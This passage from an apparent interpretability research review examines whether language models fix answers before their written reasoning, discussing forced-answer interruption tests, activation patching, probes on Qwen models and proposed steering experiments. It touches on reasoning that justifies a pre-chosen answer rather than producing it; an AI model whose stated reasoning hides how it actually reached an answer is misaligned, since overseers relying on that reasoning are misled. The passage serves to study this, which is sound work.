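If every sample gives "7", then $H$ fixes the number, but we still don't know when the model computed it. It might have computed 7 when it first read the instruction, or it might tend to output 7 whenever someone asks for a number. Resampling can therefore rule out a firm commitment, but it can't show that the model committed early. The same limit applies to couplets written under greedy decoding and to deleted sentences that reappear in a model's reasoning.

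Researchers could go further by running the model on a prompt that gives 3 as the secret number, saving the activations at "DONE", and inserting them at "DONE" in a game whose prompt gives no number. If the model then said "3" at the end, that would show that later positions can read a secret from "DONE". To find out whether they normally do, researchers would also need to block attention to "DONE" in unedited games and check whether the usual distribution of answers changed.

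### Is the answer fixed before the reasoning?

The reasoning a model writes before it answers may lead to the answer or may justify one the model already favours. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) investigates this by interrupting the model at different points in its reasoning and making it answer. It measures how much reasoning the model needs before the forced answer matches its final one. When the prompt contained a hint that gave away the answer, the two often matched from the start. Without a hint, the model often remained uncertain until later.

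As the paper acknowledges, this test measures the model's behaviour rather than the location of a plan. The hint is still in the prompt, so the model can take the answer from it each time someone interrupts. A forced answer that never changes, like a probe that succeeds at every position, therefore doesn't show whether the model stored the answer or recomputed it.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) looks for the answer in the activations instead, and presents its evidence as preliminary. A second language model, trained to answer questions about activations, reads the middle layer of Qwen3-8B at several points between the start of the response and the answer. All but one of the readings stop before the answer's own words, so they cannot get the answer from those words. But readings partway through the response can draw on the reasoning written by then, which may already favour one answer.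 The reading at the very start comes before any of that reasoning, so it is the most relevant to early commitment.

In another setting, a model's choice between two answers seems to become clear only late. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) gives models two documents that support different answers and looks for a direction in the residual stream that shows which document the model will follow. In a Qwen model, the best direction separated the two cases almost perfectly while the model was forming its answer (AUROC 0.994, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Readings at the end of the prompt and at the start of the response were much weaker. Some of the later accuracy could come from the words of the answer, although the direction also worked when the two possible answers were worded similarly. The weak early reading doesn't support the idea that Qwen stores this choice at the end of the prompt,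 but a linear reading could miss a choice stored in a more complicated form.

Researchers could test whether an early answer controls the reasoning by editing that answer before the reasoning begins. Suppose a model would normally answer A, and they change the activations at the end of the prompt to favour B. If the model still reasons to A, it has probably derived the answer again from the question or read it from another part of the prompt. If the reasoning supports A but the response ends in B, the edited activations must have influenced the final answer by a route other than the reasoning.

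If both the reasoning and the answer switch to B, the edit may have acted throughout or only on the first few sentences. Restoring the original activations partway through the reasoning, as in the test proposed for answer formats that survive brief steering, would help distinguish these two possibilities.
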